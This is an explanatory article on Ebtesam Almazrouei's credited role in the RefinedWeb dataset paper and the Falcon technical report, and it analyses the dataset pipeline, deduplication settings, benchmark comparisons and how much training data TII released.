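# Ebtesam Almazrouei's role in the RefinedWeb dataset and the Falcon technical report

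## What were the two papers, and what did Almazrouei do on them?

Falcon is a family of large language models that the Technology Innovation Institute (TII) in Abu Dhabi developed in 2022 and 2023. TII is the applied research arm of the Advanced Technology Research Council, an Abu Dhabi government body. Ebtesam Almazrouei, an Emirati AI researcher, was TII's project lead for language models in 2023 and is an author of both main papers on Falcon. In June 2023, *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (Penedo, Malartic and colleagues, 2023; "the RefinedWeb paper") introduced RefinedWeb, an English text dataset of about 5 trillion tokens taken entirely from web pages. In November, *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (Almazrouei, Alobeidli and colleagues, 2023; "the Falcon report") documented the Falcon models, which have 7, 40 and 180 billion parameters (the numbers set during training).

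Both papers came out after the first model had been in the news. The team began building its tools in August 2022 and started training in December. TII announced the 40-billion-parameter model in March 2023 and released it in May.

### The belief that strong models need curated text

A language model reads text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, it learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Much of that text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages dating back to 2008. Raw web pages are full of spam, menus and boilerplate, so developers filter them and remove repeated documents or passages (deduplication). Most then add curated corpora, which are texts from chosen sources such as books, papers or forums. The Pile, a public dataset of about 340 billion tokens, is mostly curated. Penedo and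 colleagues put its web share at 18% and used it as their main comparison.

The usual view in 2023 was that a model's quality depended on the curated share of its training data. Earlier researchers had found that untargeted web scrapes produced worse models than text people had selected. Even C4 and OSCAR, two public datasets of cleaned web text, had a reputation for producing weaker models. Developers often trained a model on the curated sources several times, to give them more weight than their size would.

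The problem was the supply of training text. Under a scaling rule that DeepMind researchers published in 2022, a model needs about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so one the size of OpenAI's GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, needs at least 3,500 billion tokens. Penedo and colleagues noted that this was twice the size of the largest training set anyone had publicly demonstrated, and ten times the size of the largest public English datasets. Curating more sources could hardly fill the gap, because each source needs its own processing, yields a limited amount of text and may bring licensing problems.

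The RefinedWeb paper argues that web text alone, with enough filtering and deduplication, can produce models as good as those trained on curated corpora. To test this, the researchers trained Falcon-RW, two research models of about 1 and 7 billion parameters, only on RefinedWeb. They compared models by zero-shot accuracy, a model's score on tasks for which it sees no worked examples. TII released both Falcon-RW models and a public extract of the dataset containing about 600 billion tokens. Falcon-7B, 40B and 180B are separate models, trained on RefinedWeb combined with some curated text.

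### Where her name stands

Almazrouei is listed eighth of nine authors on the RefinedWeb paper. The order is not alphabetical, with Guilherme Penedo first and Julien Launay last. Machine-learning papers commonly list the people who did most of the hands-on work first and the senior supervisor last. By that convention, eighth place could mean either a small share of the work or a senior role just below the top one.

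The RefinedWeb paper lists Almazrouei, Quentin Malartic, Ruxandra Cojocaru and Hamza Alobeidli under TII. It lists the other five authors, Penedo, Daniel Hesslow, Alessandro Cappelli, Baptiste Pannier and Launay, under LightOn, a Paris company that started out in 2016 making optical processors and turned to language models in 2020. Most of the team was therefore from LightOn, although the dataset carries TII's name and the authors' datasheet describes it as created and funded by TII.

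The version that Penedo and colleagues later submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, lists TII as the only institution on its title page. The nine names still carry affiliation numbers that split them into the same two groups, but the page has no key to the numbers. Almazrouei is still eighth in the published NeurIPS record, and the only change from the June order is that Alobeidli and Cappelli have swapped places.

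Neither version lists what each author did. The closest thing is an answer in the datasheet, a standard questionnaire about how a dataset was made, on who was involved in collecting the data. The authors wrote that Common Crawl had done the original collection and that "authors from this paper were involved in retrieving it and preparing it", but didn't name them.

Almazrouei's name comes first of the fourteen on the Falcon report, so the report is cited as "Almazrouei et al." A footnote on the first page explains that the list is alphabetical. In June, Penedo and colleagues had already cited Falcon-40B as "Almazrouei et al., 2023", based on a list of eleven names that is also alphabetical. The citation is correct, but the order of names doesn't show who did most of the work.

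### What Appendix A credits her with

The footnote points to Appendix A, which lists the team's contributions by area. All nine RefinedWeb authors are also among the fourteen, so their credits can be compared with their earlier affiliations. The table below covers eight of the appendix's thirteen areas and keeps its order of names. "Data ablations" are experiments in which the team trained small models on different data to see how the data affected performance.

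| Area in Appendix A | People credited | Of these, under LightOn on the RefinedWeb paper |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Web data | Penedo, Cojocaru, Malartic, Cappelli, Alobeidli | 2 of 5 |
| Curated data | Cappelli, Goffinet, Malartic, Cojocaru, Alshamsi | 1 of 5 |
| Data ablations | Launay, Cojocaru, Cappelli, Malartic, Hesslow | 3 of 5 |
| Training codebase | Pannier, Hesslow | 2 of 2 |
| Pretraining | Pannier, Launay, Hesslow | 3 of 3 |
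| Evaluation | Launay, Hesslow, Malartic | 2 of 3 |
| Paper writing | Launay, Hesslow, Cappelli, Pannier, Almazrouei | 4 of 5 |
| Leadership | Launay, Almazrouei, Debbah | 1 of 3 |

Almazrouei is credited in two of the 13 areas, leadership and paper writing, and has no credits for data, experiments, code or training. Mérouane Debbah, then chief researcher at the TII centre that housed the project, is credited only for leadership. Launay and Hesslow have eight credits each, more than anyone else, and Launay's range from hardware checks to leadership.

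The names within each area are not in alphabetical order, which suggests that the team chose the order deliberately. If it reflects how much each person contributed, Launay led and Almazrouei came second, but she did the least of the five who wrote the paper. The appendix has no explanation of the order, though, and this reading may put too much weight on it.

Appendix A is also the best available clue to who did what on the RefinedWeb paper, because "web data" in the Falcon project largely meant RefinedWeb. All five people credited with web data are among the first six names on the June paper, as are four of the five credited with data ablations. Almazrouei is not credited in either area. Her eighth place on the RefinedWeb paper therefore most likely reflects a leading role in the wider project rather than hands-on work on the dataset. This is an inference, since the appendix covers the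 Falcon models and the team drew it up several months later.

The Falcon report's credits are still the best evidence of Almazrouei's role. She and four engineers from the LightOn group wrote the report, so the credits reflect both sides. They are also specific, unlike the press releases and biographies.

### Her titles, and other accounts of who built Falcon

The Technology Innovation Institute (2023) announced the 40-billion-parameter model on 15 March 2023, giving Almazrouei's titles as director of its AI Cross-Center Unit and "project lead of LLMs" (large language models). It spelled her name "Almazroui" and said she played "a pivotal role" in building such models. By June, an author page on Amazon's cloud-computing site, AWS's *Dr. Ebtesam Almazrouei*, listed her as "Executive Director–Acting Chief AI Researcher" of the same unit and "Project Lead for LLM Projects at TII". Both sets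 of titles are consistent with the leadership credit in Appendix A. In November 2026 the Emirati newspaper Emarat Al Youm, in *«أول إماراتية» رائدة في الذكاء الاصطناعي توجّه رسالة لبنات الوطن* (2026), listed her posts as executive director for technology advisory at Abu Dhabi's Department of Finance, chair of the UN-linked AI for Good initiative, member of Kazakhstan's AI development council and trustee of the American University of Sharjah.

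Accounts of who built Falcon differ by source. In March 2023 the Technology Innovation Institute credited the AI Cross-Center Unit and did not mention LightOn. It described the unit as the team behind an earlier Arabic model called Noor.

LightOn has said almost as little about TII. When it offered shares to the public in November 2024, LightOn (2024) told investors that it had supplied Forge, its service for organisations that want their own model, to "a research institute in EMEA" (Europe, the Middle East and Africa) before its 2023 customers. In French Tech Journal's *LightOn IPO Tear Down*, a journalist who went through the company's filing found that almost all the revenue from its custom-model business came from a single customer. TII would fit both descriptions, since the RefinedWeb paper lists five people from LightOn and the work began in August 2022. But neither source names the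 institute or the customer, so a paid contract between LightOn and TII remains a plausible guess.

The engineers who left have been more direct. Launay, Hesslow and Pannier moved to Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models, and then founded a startup called Adaptive. Kahn (2024), in the *Fortune* article *Team behind popular Falcon AI models unveils new startup with $20 million*, first called them "the team that built" Falcon and later "part of the team", and did not mention Almazrouei. A biography of Launay, Cryptologic Foundation's *Julien Launay*, places him at TII from 2022 to 2023, "leading the development of Falcon-180B", and at LightOn from 2019 to 2023. This overlap may explain how the same people could appear under LightOn on one paper and under TII on the other. Pannier, in a first-person profile for the R.AI.SE Summit conference, *Baptiste Pannier*, wrote that he joined LightOn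 in 2021 and was "a key contributor" to Falcon's pretraining code. A company profile, AI Engineer's *Adaptive ML*, also lists Cappelli among the founders and describes the group as alumni of LightOn and Hugging Face, without mentioning TII.

All of these sources were promoting a national project, a share offer or a new company. Appendix A supports most of them in part. Pannier's description of his own work matches his credit for the training codebase. The three founders in *Fortune* are the only three people credited with pretraining, so "the team that built Falcon" is a fair name for them if building means the training runs. The name leaves out people who worked on the data, including Penedo, who did not join the startup, and Malartic, Cojocaru and Alobeidli, who were on the TII side. TII's March announcement, in turn, gives no sign that an outside company's staff were involved.

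The claims that Almazrouei was project lead and that Launay led the development of Falcon-180B can both be true. Launay's other credits are technical, unlike Almazrouei's, which suggests that Launay was the technical lead and Almazrouei headed the programme inside TII. Nobody involved has described the division that way, though.

These sources also don't show which decisions were hers. She may have chosen to rely on web data, bring in the LightOn engineers, publish only part of RefinedWeb or release the models openly, or she may have approved what Launay, Debbah or TII's management proposed. A leadership credit is compatible with any of these possibilities. For the writing, Appendix A doesn't distinguish people who drafted whole sections from those who revised them.

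### What she said about the releases

Almazrouei's public statements from 2023 are announcements in which she speaks for TII as "we". The first is in TII's March release, alongside remarks by its chief executive, Ray O. Johnson, and by Debbah. Her quotation runs over two paragraphs. Only the first is attributed to her by name, but it has no closing quotation mark, so by convention the second is hers too. In the second, more technical paragraph, she credited a "state-of-the-art data pipeline" for Falcon's results and said the team had kept the model fairly small "with unprecedented data quality". She also congratulated "the entire team" without naming anyone.

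This shows that TII was already presenting data as the reason for Falcon's performance more than two months before the RefinedWeb paper. She did not say where the data came from or that the team had set out to avoid using curated text.

Her June statements are closer to the papers' subject. CXO Insight Middle East's *Falcon 40B Takes Flight* (2023) carried an Amazon Web Services announcement with two passages under her name. The first comes from a blog post that, according to the AWS author page, was "co-written with" her, so some of the wording may be Amazon's. In that passage she called Falcon-40B the world's top-ranking open-source language model and said its trillion tokens of training data included "RefinedWeb enhanced with curated corpora".

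That last phrase is accurate. In the same month that Penedo and colleagues, including Almazrouei, argued that web text was enough by itself, she described curated text as an enhancement to it in TII's best-known model. The two statements are consistent because the paper's claim was based on Falcon-RW, not Falcon-40B. Falcon-40B's success is therefore not proof of the web-only argument, since that model was also trained on curated text, as she said.

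In the second June passage, she presented the model's open release as evidence of the UAE's commitment to "fostering collaboration, promoting transparency, and supporting innovation and research" in AI. Anyone could download the model under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, but she did not mention that TII was withholding most of the RefinedWeb dataset.

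## How was RefinedWeb made, and did its experiments show that web data is enough?

The RefinedWeb experiments support training on web text alone for English-language tasks and models of up to about 7 billion parameters. They offer weaker support for the paper's stronger claim, that web text beats curated text. Much of the performance gap between the datasets came from how thoroughly each had been cleaned.

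### The pipeline, step by step

Penedo and colleagues wanted 3 to 6 trillion tokens, enough to train models of 40 to 200 billion parameters, so they built a series of automatic steps called MacroData Refinement. The table gives the share of Common Crawl left after each step, as reported in the NeurIPS version of their paper. They counted pages for the first three steps and tokens after that, so the later figures are not strictly shares of pages.

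| Step | What it removes | Share left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| URL filtering | Adult and fraudulent sites, common curated sources | 97.8% |
| Text extraction | Pages that yield no usable text | 96.3% |
| Language identification | Pages not in English | 47.5% |
| Repetition removal | Pages that keep repeating lines or phrases | 36.0% |
| Document rules | Machine-made spam, keyword lists | 30.2% |
| Line corrections | Leftover buttons, menus and counters | 23.3% |
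| Fuzzy deduplication | Near-copies of other pages | 14.5% |
| Exact deduplication | Passages that also occur elsewhere | 11.7% |

The team first filtered pages by address alone, which takes much less computation than processing their text. They started with a public blocklist of 4.6 million domains, nearly all of them adult sites. In a trial on 832 million pages, 0.73% matched the list. The researchers checked by hand every address with more than 4,000 matches, and removed blogging platforms and pop-culture sites from the list. They also scored addresses by the words in them. One word from the strictest list was enough to ban a page, even if a spammer had broken the word up with dots. Milder words, such as "webcam", counted only if there were at least two.

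Common Crawl offers each page both as raw HTML and as extracted text. The extracted text still contained menus and advertisements, so the team used the HTML and extracted the main content with trafilatura, an open-source tool. A small classifier then identified each page's language. The team dropped pages whose top language score was below 0.65, which usually had no natural text, and kept only the English pages from the rest. This step left about 48% of the original pages.

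The next two steps used rules from DeepMind's work on its Gopher model to discard pages with too much internal repetition, an unusual length or too many symbols per word. After reading samples, the team wrote its own line corrections, which deleted lines that were mostly capitals, only numbers, a single word or a counter such as "3 likes", and trimmed phrases such as "Read more..." from short lines. If the flagged lines made up more than 5% of a page's words, the whole page was discarded. About 23% of Common Crawl remained after these steps.

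Deduplication halved the data again, to about 12% of the original. The team couldn't deduplicate everything at once, so it split Common Crawl into 100 parts and processed them one at a time. Common Crawl often revisits pages that haven't changed, so the team kept a list of the addresses it had already accepted and removed them from later parts. Near-copies at different addresses could still survive if they fell into different parts.

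### Why the team avoided learned filters and left out Wikipedia

Many developers train a small model to recognise "good" web pages, using text they already trust as examples. Penedo and colleagues avoided this because earlier research had found that such classifiers remove too much text from minorities. The only learned model they used to filter pages directly was a language classifier, though a toxicity classifier, ToxicBERT, helped them find words for the lists they used to filter web addresses. C4's creators had banned pages for words in their text, but Penedo and colleagues decided against this because it tends to remove medical and legal pages.

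The team also blocked Wikipedia, arXiv, GitHub, Reddit, Stack Overflow and several other sites that supply The Pile. They did this partly to make the test more convincing, since Wikipedia makes up a significant part of C4 and a "web" dataset full of Wikipedia would be a poor test of ordinary web pages. They also wanted people to be able to combine RefinedWeb with curated corpora later without having to remove the overlap.

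The block works by domain, so copies of Wikipedia articles on other sites may have got through. RefinedWeb's most common sources include CNN, the New York Times, Springer and BioMed Central, as well as Blogspot and WordPress. "Web data only" therefore means that nobody chose which sources to include, though a lot of the text had been through an editor.

### How fuzzy deduplication works, and a slip in the paper

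The deduplication methods come from Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*. They found that one 61-word sentence appeared more than 60,000 times in C4. Models they trained on deduplicated text reproduced memorised passages about a tenth as often, with no loss of accuracy.

Fuzzy deduplication looks for pages that are almost the same. The software breaks each page into overlapping runs of five tokens. The similarity of two pages, *s*, is the number of runs they share divided by the number of different runs in the two pages together. Comparing every pair among billions of pages would take far too long, so the team used a shortcut called MinHash:

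1. A hash function turns every five-token run into a number, and the software keeps only the smallest number for each page. The chance that two pages have the same smallest number is *s*.
2. The software repeats this with 9,000 different hash functions, so each page ends up with 9,000 numbers.
3. It divides the numbers into *b* buckets of *r* each, and treats two pages as duplicates if all the numbers in at least one bucket match.

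The chance that one whole bucket matches is *s^r*, and the chance that none of them does is (1 − *s^r*)^*b*. The chance of catching a pair is therefore:

P = 1 − (1 − s^r)^b

Penedo and colleagues describe 20 buckets of 450 hashes in the main text, but 450 buckets of 20 in the appendix. Both total 9,000 hashes, but they differ greatly in how well they catch similar pages. If two pages have a similarity of 0.8, a bucket of 20 hashes matches with probability 0.8^20, or about 0.0115. The chance that all 450 buckets fail is 0.9885^450, or about 0.005, so the software catches the pair more than 99% of the time. With 20 buckets of 450 hashes, the chance of catching the pair is practically zero.

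| Similarity of two pages | Caught with 450 buckets of 20 | Caught with 20 buckets of 450 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.70 | 30% | practically 0% |
| 0.75 | 76% | practically 0% |
| 0.80 | over 99% | practically 0% |
| 0.95 | practically 100% | practically 0% |
| 0.99 | practically 100% | 20% |

The second setting has a 50% chance of matching two pages only when their similarity reaches about 0.993. It would miss two 200-token pages that differ by one token in the middle. Each page has 196 five-token runs, and the changed token affects five of them, so the pages share 191 of 201 distinct runs, a similarity of 0.95.

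The appendix is almost certainly right. Penedo and colleagues write there that they used the same parameters as Lee and colleagues, whose formula has 450 buckets of 20 hashes each. They also report that the step was good at finding licences that differ only in the names, which the other setting would mostly miss. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) also attributes 450 buckets of 20 to RefinedWeb, and *DataComp-LM* (2024) attributes the same setting to Lee and colleagues. The NeurIPS version of the RefinedWeb paper still has the mistake in its main text. This looks like an error in the description and not in the dataset, but outsiders can't check directly because TII did not release the code.

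The team changed one step of the earlier method. Lee and colleagues checked each suspected pair with a slower, more accurate comparison before calling it a duplicate. Penedo and colleagues skipped this check because they had plenty of data and cared more about catching duplicates than about losing good pages. They also grouped matches in chains, so if page A matched B and B matched C, all three went into one cluster and they kept only one page. Some pages that weren't duplicates must have been lost this way.

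### Removing repeated passages

Exact deduplication finds passages that appear word for word in more than one place. The software joins all the pages into one long text and sorts every ending of that text alphabetically, which puts repeated passages next to each other. Lee and colleagues illustrate this with the word "banana", where "ana" comes just before "anana" in the sorted list, exposing the repeated "ana". The team deleted every copy of any match longer than 50 tokens, which can leave a page broken off mid-sentence. The fuzzy step, by contrast, keeps one page from each cluster.

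An early experiment with 1-billion-parameter models suggests that exact deduplication mattered more for quality than fuzzy deduplication. Average accuracy on three tasks was 43.5% with filtering alone, 46.6% after adding fuzzy deduplication, 47.2% with exact deduplication instead, and 47.1% with both. The team kept the fuzzy step because it shrank the data by nearly 40% before the exact step, which has to hold the entire dataset in memory. Dropping whole pages that contained too much repeated text did slightly better, at 48.0%, but would have left too little text to reach 5 trillion tokens.

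### RefinedWeb against other datasets

For the main comparison, the team trained models of two sizes, changing only the dataset within each size. The smaller models had 1 billion parameters and were trained on 27 billion tokens, and the larger ones had 3 billion parameters and were trained on 60 billion tokens. The scores below are average zero-shot accuracy on six English tasks, such as completing sentences and answering science questions. Guessing would score 37.5%. The last column shows the smaller model's score when trained on a version of the dataset that the team had filtered and deduplicated with its own methods.

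| Training text | 1B model | 3B model | 1B model, text cleaned by the team |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RefinedWeb | 56.2% | 59.8% | already cleaned |
| C4 (web) | 55.7% | 59.6% | 56.4% |
| OSCAR-21.09 (web) | 55.0% | 59.1% | 55.5% |
| The Pile (mostly curated) | 53.4% | 57.9% | 55.2% |
| OSCAR-22.01 (web, not deduplicated) | 52.7% | 55.9% | 55.4% |
| Raw web text from the pipeline | 52.7% | 57.4% | 56.2% (RefinedWeb) |

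The RefinedWeb paper gives no error margins for these scores. Five months later, Almazrouei and colleagues reprinted them in the Falcon report with a standard deviation of 0.69 points, their estimate of the noise in data experiments, based on ten training runs on different subsets of The Pile. The difference between two models' scores includes the noise in both, so its standard deviation is about 0.98 points (0.69 × √2).

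By that measure, RefinedWeb's half-point lead over C4 means very little, and the Falcon report calls it inconclusive. The lead over The Pile is 2.8 points for the smaller models and 1.9 for the larger ones, roughly three and two standard deviations. Two results that size in the same direction are unlikely to be due to chance. The Falcon report lists only four tasks for this average, yet its scores are identical to those the earlier paper gives for six. The true margin may be somewhat different, but it would have to be much larger to change either conclusion.

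C4 also beat The Pile, by 2.3 points. This supports the general case for web text, since C4 had been public for years and was built without the new pipeline. It also means RefinedWeb's main advantage over C4 was size. Almazrouei and colleagues pointed out that C4's roughly 360 billion tokens were too few for the Falcon models.

### How much of the gap was down to cleaning?

Filtering and deduplicating The Pile closed almost two-thirds of its gap with RefinedWeb (last column of the table). Filtering alone raised The Pile's score by 0.8 points, deduplication alone by 1.1, and the two together by 1.8, to 55.2%. The remaining gap of one point is about one standard deviation, so it could easily be noise.

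The experiment therefore compares well-cleaned web text with less well-cleaned curated text. It shows that web text can match curated text, and the paper's argument about supply depends on that result. It doesn't show that web text is better when both are cleaned the same way, though the title's "Outperforming Curated Corpora" might suggest it.

Training settings also affected the comparison. In the Falcon report, weight decay, a common technique that keeps a model's parameters from growing too large, helped models trained on The Pile more than models trained on RefinedWeb. It narrowed RefinedWeb's lead from 4.2 points to 3.4 on three tasks, and from 1.8 points to 0.3 on a broader set of nine. The nine-task result is doubtful, however, because another table in the report shows what appears to be the same RefinedWeb model scoring 1.2 points higher.

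The evidence for deduplication is more consistent than the evidence for filtering. Deduplication raised the scores of all four outside datasets, though only the 2.9-point gain on OSCAR-22.01 is clearly larger than the noise. Filtering slightly lowered OSCAR-22.01's score. The Pythia researchers, however, had trained a family of models on The Pile and found that deduplicating the dataset made little difference. Penedo and colleagues suggested that duplicates in web text, which are often spam, may do more harm than duplicates in curated text. They also noted that their method had removed 45% of The Pile, compared with 30% for Pythia's.

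C4 scored 56.4% after cleaning, slightly above RefinedWeb, but the difference was again well within the noise. The authors acknowledged that combining C4's strict rules with their own might produce better text, but said that doing so would reject too much text to leave trillions of tokens.

The Pile has the same supply problem. Cleaning removed 66% of it, which would leave roughly 115 billion tokens. Training on 350 billion tokens would mean going through the cleaned version three times. This shortage may be the best argument for RefinedWeb, and it holds even if web text is no better than curated text.

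### Falcon-RW against GPT-3 and models trained on The Pile

In the larger test, the team trained the two Falcon-RW models on 350 billion tokens of RefinedWeb each, and a 1-billion-parameter control model on the same amount of text from The Pile. The RefinedWeb paper shows the results only as charts, but the Falcon report gives average scores on five tasks. Babbage and curie are versions of GPT-3 that OpenAI offered through its paid service. Compute is in petaflop/s-days, a measure of the total calculation used in training.

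| Model | Training text | Compute | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Falcon-RW 1B | RefinedWeb | 32 | 50.1% |
| GPT-3 babbage | OpenAI's private mix | 27 | 47.8% |
| The team's 1B control | The Pile | 32 | 47.1% |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | The Pile | 34 | 44.3% |
| Falcon-RW 7B | RefinedWeb | 182 | 55.3% |
| GPT-3 curie | OpenAI's private mix | 140 | 53.7% |
| GPT-J 6B | The Pile | 187 | 53.5% |

The control, trained on The Pile, is the most informative comparison because it shares Falcon-RW's code and settings. Falcon-RW beat it by 3 points, so the advantage at this size seems to come from the data. But the team did not apply its own cleaning to the control's copy of The Pile, and nobody trained a model of this size on a copy cleaned that way. There was also no 7-billion-parameter control. GPT-J is the closest substitute, with nearly the same compute, but other people built it with different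 code.

The comparison with GPT-3 is looser. Falcon-RW 7B used 30% more compute than curie, and Almazrouei and colleagues acknowledged that longer training gave their models a small advantage. The scores also depend on the testing method. OpenAI's published results for GPT-3, which came from a different test setup, were higher than the results researchers got by running the standard test software on babbage and curie. Almazrouei and colleagues say their models match GPT-3, which is a fair summary. Each Falcon-RW model was also trained only once, because repeating the training would have cost too much.

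The RefinedWeb paper leaves Meta's LLaMA models, released a few months earlier, out of its comparison. Even the smallest LLaMA had used 2.5 times as much compute as Falcon-RW 7B, the paper's largest model, so a difference in scores would reveal little about the data. That reason is sound, but the paper applies it inconsistently, because it includes Google's PaLM-8B, which at 466 petaflop/s-days used about 2.6 times as much compute as Falcon-RW 7B. Including LLaMA with a caveat about compute would have shown how Falcon-RW compared with the strongest open models of the time.

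### What the tests left out

The headline results all come from English language tasks, and none tests programming. The pipeline had also blocked GitHub and Stack Overflow, two obvious sources of code. In the June paper, Penedo and colleagues concluded that web data alone could match curated data, without limiting the claim to particular tasks. In the NeurIPS version, they narrowed it to "natural language tasks" and added that they did not think web data alone was enough for strong performance in code or mathematics. They advised developers to add a code dataset. But they also found that models trained on RefinedWeb did better on PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions, than models trained on The Pile, which includes PubMed, so leaving out a specialist source isn't always a handicap.

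Web-only training did worse on a different measure, how well a model predicts unfamiliar text. On Wikipedia articles, the 1-billion-parameter RefinedWeb model scored 0.66 bits per byte, against 0.64 for the control trained on The Pile (lower is better). The difference is small, and the RefinedWeb paper plausibly attributes most of it to Wikipedia's distinctive layout, which was absent from the model's training data.

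The experiments also fell well short of the scale RefinedWeb was meant for. The Falcon-RW models were trained on 350 billion tokens, about 7% of the full dataset, and the larger one has less than a fifth as many parameters as the smallest model the pipeline was designed to supply. The larger Falcon models don't show whether web data alone is enough at that scale, because their training data included curated text.

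## What did the Falcon report claim, and how much of the data could outsiders inspect?

TII presented Falcon-180B as one of the three best language models in the world. The Falcon report's test results support this for English-language tasks, at least among the models the team compared, but not for writing code. Outsiders could inspect at most 17% of the training text, and none of the curated part.

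### How good was Falcon-180B?

Almazrouei and colleagues described Falcon-180B's training as the largest run that anyone had openly documented. The model processed 3.5 trillion tokens on up to 4,096 Nvidia A100 chips in Amazon's cloud. Training took 43,500 petaflop/s-days of compute, more than 15 times as much as Falcon-40B. The qualification "openly documented" matters because Google and OpenAI had not published the size of PaLM-2 or GPT-4. The researchers had to rely on press reports and leaks, which suggested that both models had used more compute than Falcon-180B.

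The comparison with PaLM-2 Large, the biggest version of Google's model, covers 16 English tasks with one worked example each. Falcon-180B averaged 77.1% and PaLM-2 Large 77.5%. Falcon did better on eight tasks, worse on seven and equally well on one. Its worst result was on ANLI, a set of deliberately difficult questions about whether one statement follows from another, where it trailed by 10 points. Without ANLI, its average would have been slightly higher than PaLM-2 Large's. The team left out a few of Google's tasks because it hadn't set them up, but it is still fair to describe the two models as nearly equal.

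The comparison with OpenAI's models is more mixed. The tests below cover common sense (HellaSwag and Winogrande), school science (ARC Challenge), exam questions in many subjects (MMLU) and short Python programs (HumanEval).

| Test | GPT-3.5 | Falcon-180B | GPT-4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HellaSwag | 85.5% | 89.0% | 95.3% |
| Winogrande | 81.6% | 87.1% | 87.5% |
| ARC Challenge | 85.2% | 87.8% | 96.3% |
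| MMLU | 70.0% | 70.6% | 86.5% |
| HumanEval | 48.1% | 35.4% | 67.0% |

Almazrouei and colleagues placed Falcon-180B between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. This is correct on the four language tests, though its lead over GPT-3.5 on MMLU is tiny. Falcon-180B was well behind both models on code. The report has no scores for Anthropic's Claude, so the top-three ranking leaves out at least one serious competitor.

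Falcon-180B beat the largest version of Meta's LLaMA 2, an open model with 70 billion parameters, but by only 1.7 points on MMLU. Training compute grows roughly with parameters times tokens, so Falcon-180B used about 4.5 times as much as LLaMA 2 (180 billion parameters × 3.5 trillion tokens, against 70 billion × 2 trillion).

Some of the scores depend heavily on the format of the prompt. When the prompt listed the possible answers, Falcon-180B's score rose from 63.7% to 83.5% on ARC Challenge and from 47.6% to 76.4% on OpenBookQA, both science tests. The team tried to match other developers' formats, but most developers don't publish their prompts. The team used the higher OpenBookQA figure in a table where LLaMA 2 70B scores 60.2%. It isn't clear whether Meta's model was also given the options, so I would put little weight on Falcon's 16-point lead.

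The smaller Falcon models did poorly on MMLU. Falcon-7B scored 28.0%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, while LLaMA 2 7B scored 45.3%. Falcon-40B scored 57.0%, compared with 62.6% for LLaMA 2 34B. Both LLaMA models had used more compute, but Almazrouei and colleagues suggested that Falcon's training text was another cause, because it was mostly web pages and included few of the technical sources that resemble MMLU's questions.

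The Falcon report also acknowledges other weaknesses. The team did most of its research before December 2022, using models far smaller than the ones it later built. The Falcon models could handle only 2,048 tokens at a time, which is short for long conversations or code. In a trial with 15 annotators and 250 prompts, the version of Falcon-40B that scored best on a standard language benchmark was the least liked. High scores on such tests therefore don't guarantee a good chatbot. The report recommends safety checks before anyone uses the models.

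### The 16% that was not web text

All three Falcon models used the same mixture of sources. The token counts below are for Falcon-180B.

| Source | Share | Tokens used |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RefinedWeb (English) | 76% | 2,700 billion |
| Web pages in other European languages | 8% | 400 billion |
| Books (Project Gutenberg) | 6% | 214 billion |
| Conversations (Reddit, Stack Overflow, Hacker News, chat logs, YouTube subtitles) | 5% | 168 billion |
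| Code (GitHub) | 3% | 115 billion |
| Technical text (arXiv, PubMed, US patents, Wikipedia) | 2% | 57 billion |

Web pages made up 84% of the training mixture and curated text 16%. The team had blocked several of the curated sources, including Wikipedia, Reddit and GitHub, from RefinedWeb and then added them to the mixture separately. No source is repeated, unlike in the training data of many earlier models.

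The numbers don't quite add up. The token counts total 3,654 billion, and 400 billion would be 11% of 3,500 billion, not 8%. The figure for books is harder to explain. Project Gutenberg, a free library of mostly out-of-copyright books, had about 70,000 titles in 2023, so 214 billion tokens would mean around 3 million per title, several times the length of *War and Peace*. Either the count is wrong or the books came from more places than the table lists. Outsiders can't tell which, because TII published no datasheet for the curated text.

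### Did the curated text help?

The team tested this with models of 1 billion parameters, each trained on 30 billion tokens. They replaced 1%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of RefinedWeb with one kind of curated text, either books, conversations or technical writing. They filtered and deduplicated the curated text in much the same way as the web pages, so this is a fairer test than RefinedWeb's main comparison with The Pile.

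No amount of books, technical text or conversations significantly improved the models' average accuracy on English tasks. Books and technical text made the models clearly worse when they exceeded 50% of the training data. Conversations did the least damage, even at 100%. Almazrouei and colleagues suspected that books and papers are less varied than the web, and that conversations did less damage because they are more diverse and full of questions and answers, like the tests.

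This experiment added only one category at a time. In a separate comparison, the team trained one small model on the full Falcon mixture and another on RefinedWeb alone. The first model scored 0.3 points higher on one set of tasks, 0.4 higher on a second and 1.1 lower on a third, so neither was clearly better.

The Falcon team included curated text anyway because they thought it would make the models useful for more kinds of work than their tests covered, and that small amounts were unlikely to do harm. They added conversational text to suit chatbots, and code because programming is a major use of AI assistants. By the time they wrote the report, they thought 3% code had been too little and that they had enough code to reach 10% to 30%.

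The experiment is good evidence that curated text added little to performance on short English tests at this scale. It can't show that curated text was useless to Falcon, because the tests left out code and long documents, where the authors expected it to help.

### What TII released and what it kept

| Part of the project | What outsiders could get |
| --- | --- |
| Falcon and Falcon-RW models | The full trained models |
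| Training method | A detailed description, with short code samples |
| English RefinedWeb | About 600 of 5,000 billion tokens |
| Other European web text | Nothing |
| Curated text | A list of sources |
| Data-processing software | A description, but no code |

The public extract contains 968 million web pages, according to its download page, Technology Innovation Institute's *Falcon RefinedWeb*. Each page comes with its address, the time Common Crawl collected it and links to any images. The extract takes up 2.8 terabytes once unpacked.

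The extract's 600 billion tokens equal 17% of Falcon-180B's training text, so at most 17% of that text is public. The share could be lower because the model was trained on only about half of the English RefinedWeb, and that half may leave out much of the extract. The extract is about 12% of the English dataset, which supplied 76% of the training text. If the extract and the half used for training were both chosen at random, only about 9% of the training text would be public (0.12 × 0.76).

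In the abstract of the NeurIPS version, Penedo and colleagues put the extract at 500 billion tokens, but the datasheet in that version still lists 600 billion. The two figures probably describe the same files, since the download page gives a range of 500 to 650 billion, depending on how the software splits text into tokens.

The authors wrote in the NeurIPS datasheet that they had limited the release "for commercial reasons". They also described the extract as a random sample, so researchers can use it to estimate what kinds of pages RefinedWeb contains, but they can't check whether Falcon learned from a particular page outside the extract. They also can't easily study what the filters removed, because TII kept the software private and Penedo and colleagues had saved intermediate versions for only about 5% of the data.

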